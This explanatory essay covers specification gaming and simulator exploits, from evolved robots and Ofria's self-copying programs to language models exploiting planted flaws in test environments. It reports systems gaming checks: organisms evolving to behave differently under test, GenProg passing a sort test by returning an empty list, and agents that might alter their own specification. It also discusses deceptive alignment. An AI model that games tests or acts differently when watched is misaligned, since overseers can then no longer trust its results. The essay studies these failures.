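Usage varies even within one organisation. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reserves specification gaming for incorrect specifications, and links goal misgeneralisation to specifications that leave several goals open. Flat ground does not determine how a worm should handle bumps, so under this usage the worm would no longer be an obvious case of gaming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, whereas Krakovna and colleagues discuss it as part of the specification problem.

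### Exploits as free debugging

Exploits can also be useful. Lehman and colleagues argue that evolution debugs simulators efficiently because it exposes faults that would otherwise stay hidden. Even the original developers of Q*bert hadn't known about the blinking platforms, although they had worked on a different version of the game. Feldt's overflow led to proposals that researchers later recognised as an early contribution to search-based software engineering.

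A strange but physically possible success can reveal a fault in the simulator. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm when the search suddenly began taking five times as long. They watched the arm turn its elbow slowly away from the target and then whip it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. It moved this way because a change to the simulator had disabled the main motor.

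Krakovna and colleagues partly accept this favourable view. An exploit is a good sign when an experiment tests whether an algorithm can maximise a score, but it becomes a problem when somebody wants the algorithm to perform the intended task.

The debugging still takes work, though. A search tends to expose the bugs that raise scores, and someone has to examine the highest-scoring solutions. Repairs can also take more rounds than people will tolerate. William Punch worked with physicists to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next search produced a result that violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

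### From simulators to other AI systems

Krakovna and colleagues argue that these cases are relevant to AI systems outside simulators, even though the real world has no simulator bugs. They give the example of a hypothetical system that manages traffic. Its designers might assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes, much as Code Bullet relied on the physics engine. A sufficiently capable system could find and exploit them. Designers are likely to make more such assumptions as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

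The argument extends to other systems that combine a search, a score and a false assumption, but the specific mechanisms don't transfer. Knowing how Euler's method adds energy, for example, won't help anyone secure a traffic system. Bugs that aren't physical can also be exploited. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes tests of language models in software environments with planted flaws. Models that read a planted solution file won reliably more often. Results for planted logical bugs were mixed, because the models sometimes triggered a bug without turning it into a win.

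A bigger difference is that an evolved controller has no model of its designer, so the swimmer can't know that anyone wanted it to swim properly. The main concern in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is deceptive alignment, in which a system knows that its goal differs from what people want and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. The swimmer's twitching is not evidence that this will happen.

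Still, behaviour can look deceptive without such knowledge. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, he tested the mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

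Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by chance and copied faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line. The programs had evolved to behave differently under test without any awareness of him.

Exploits also seem less dangerous in a simulator than in the real world. A swimmer that depends on false physics achieves little in real water, whereas a system that exploits a bug in the software it actually runs on can keep benefiting from it. Krakovna and colleagues add that an agent confined to a simulator can't alter its own specification. In the real world, the specification is stored on a computer or in somebody's head, and a capable agent might influence either.

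### Gaps between training and use

Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, asks why AI has transformed programming and mathematics but not law or sales. Lee starts by observing that in simulation, robots can learn to walk more easily than to hammer a nail. Brian Machado, who runs a robotics company, explains that "the floor doesn't do anything", while hammering depends on the exact forces between hand and hammer.

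Lee applies the same reasoning to office work. Programming languages have precise rules, and the proof checker Lean can verify mathematical proofs, so what a model learns in training works in use. Most other professions involve people and the wider world, which are almost impossible to simulate. Lee therefore doubts the common expectation that AI will begin to cause massive disruption in those professions in 2027 or 2028.

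Some direct evidence of such gaps comes from tests, cited by Liu and colleagues, in which language models had to call software tools. When the instructions changed from English to Chinese, the error rate of one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often chose the right tool but filled in its settings in Chinese, which the software couldn't use. Simulated users are another source of error, according to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), because they can differ from real users in how they write, how much they reveal at a time and when they ask for clarification. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents can overfit to the limited range of situations in artificial training environments.

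These are mostly failures of narrow training, and none requires a model to exploit anything. The argument also makes simulation sound easier than it is. Evolved robots can exploit errors in a simulated floor, as Cheney's vibrating robots did, and walking controllers often need varied physics or a corrected motor model before they transfer. Lee's examples also combine two advantages, being able to simulate a task and being able to check the result, and Lean provides only the second.

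Closing the gap between training and use wouldn't remove errors in the measure of success. GenProg ran real programs, so it didn't rely on a physics simulator. The researchers used it to repair a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list has no items out of order.
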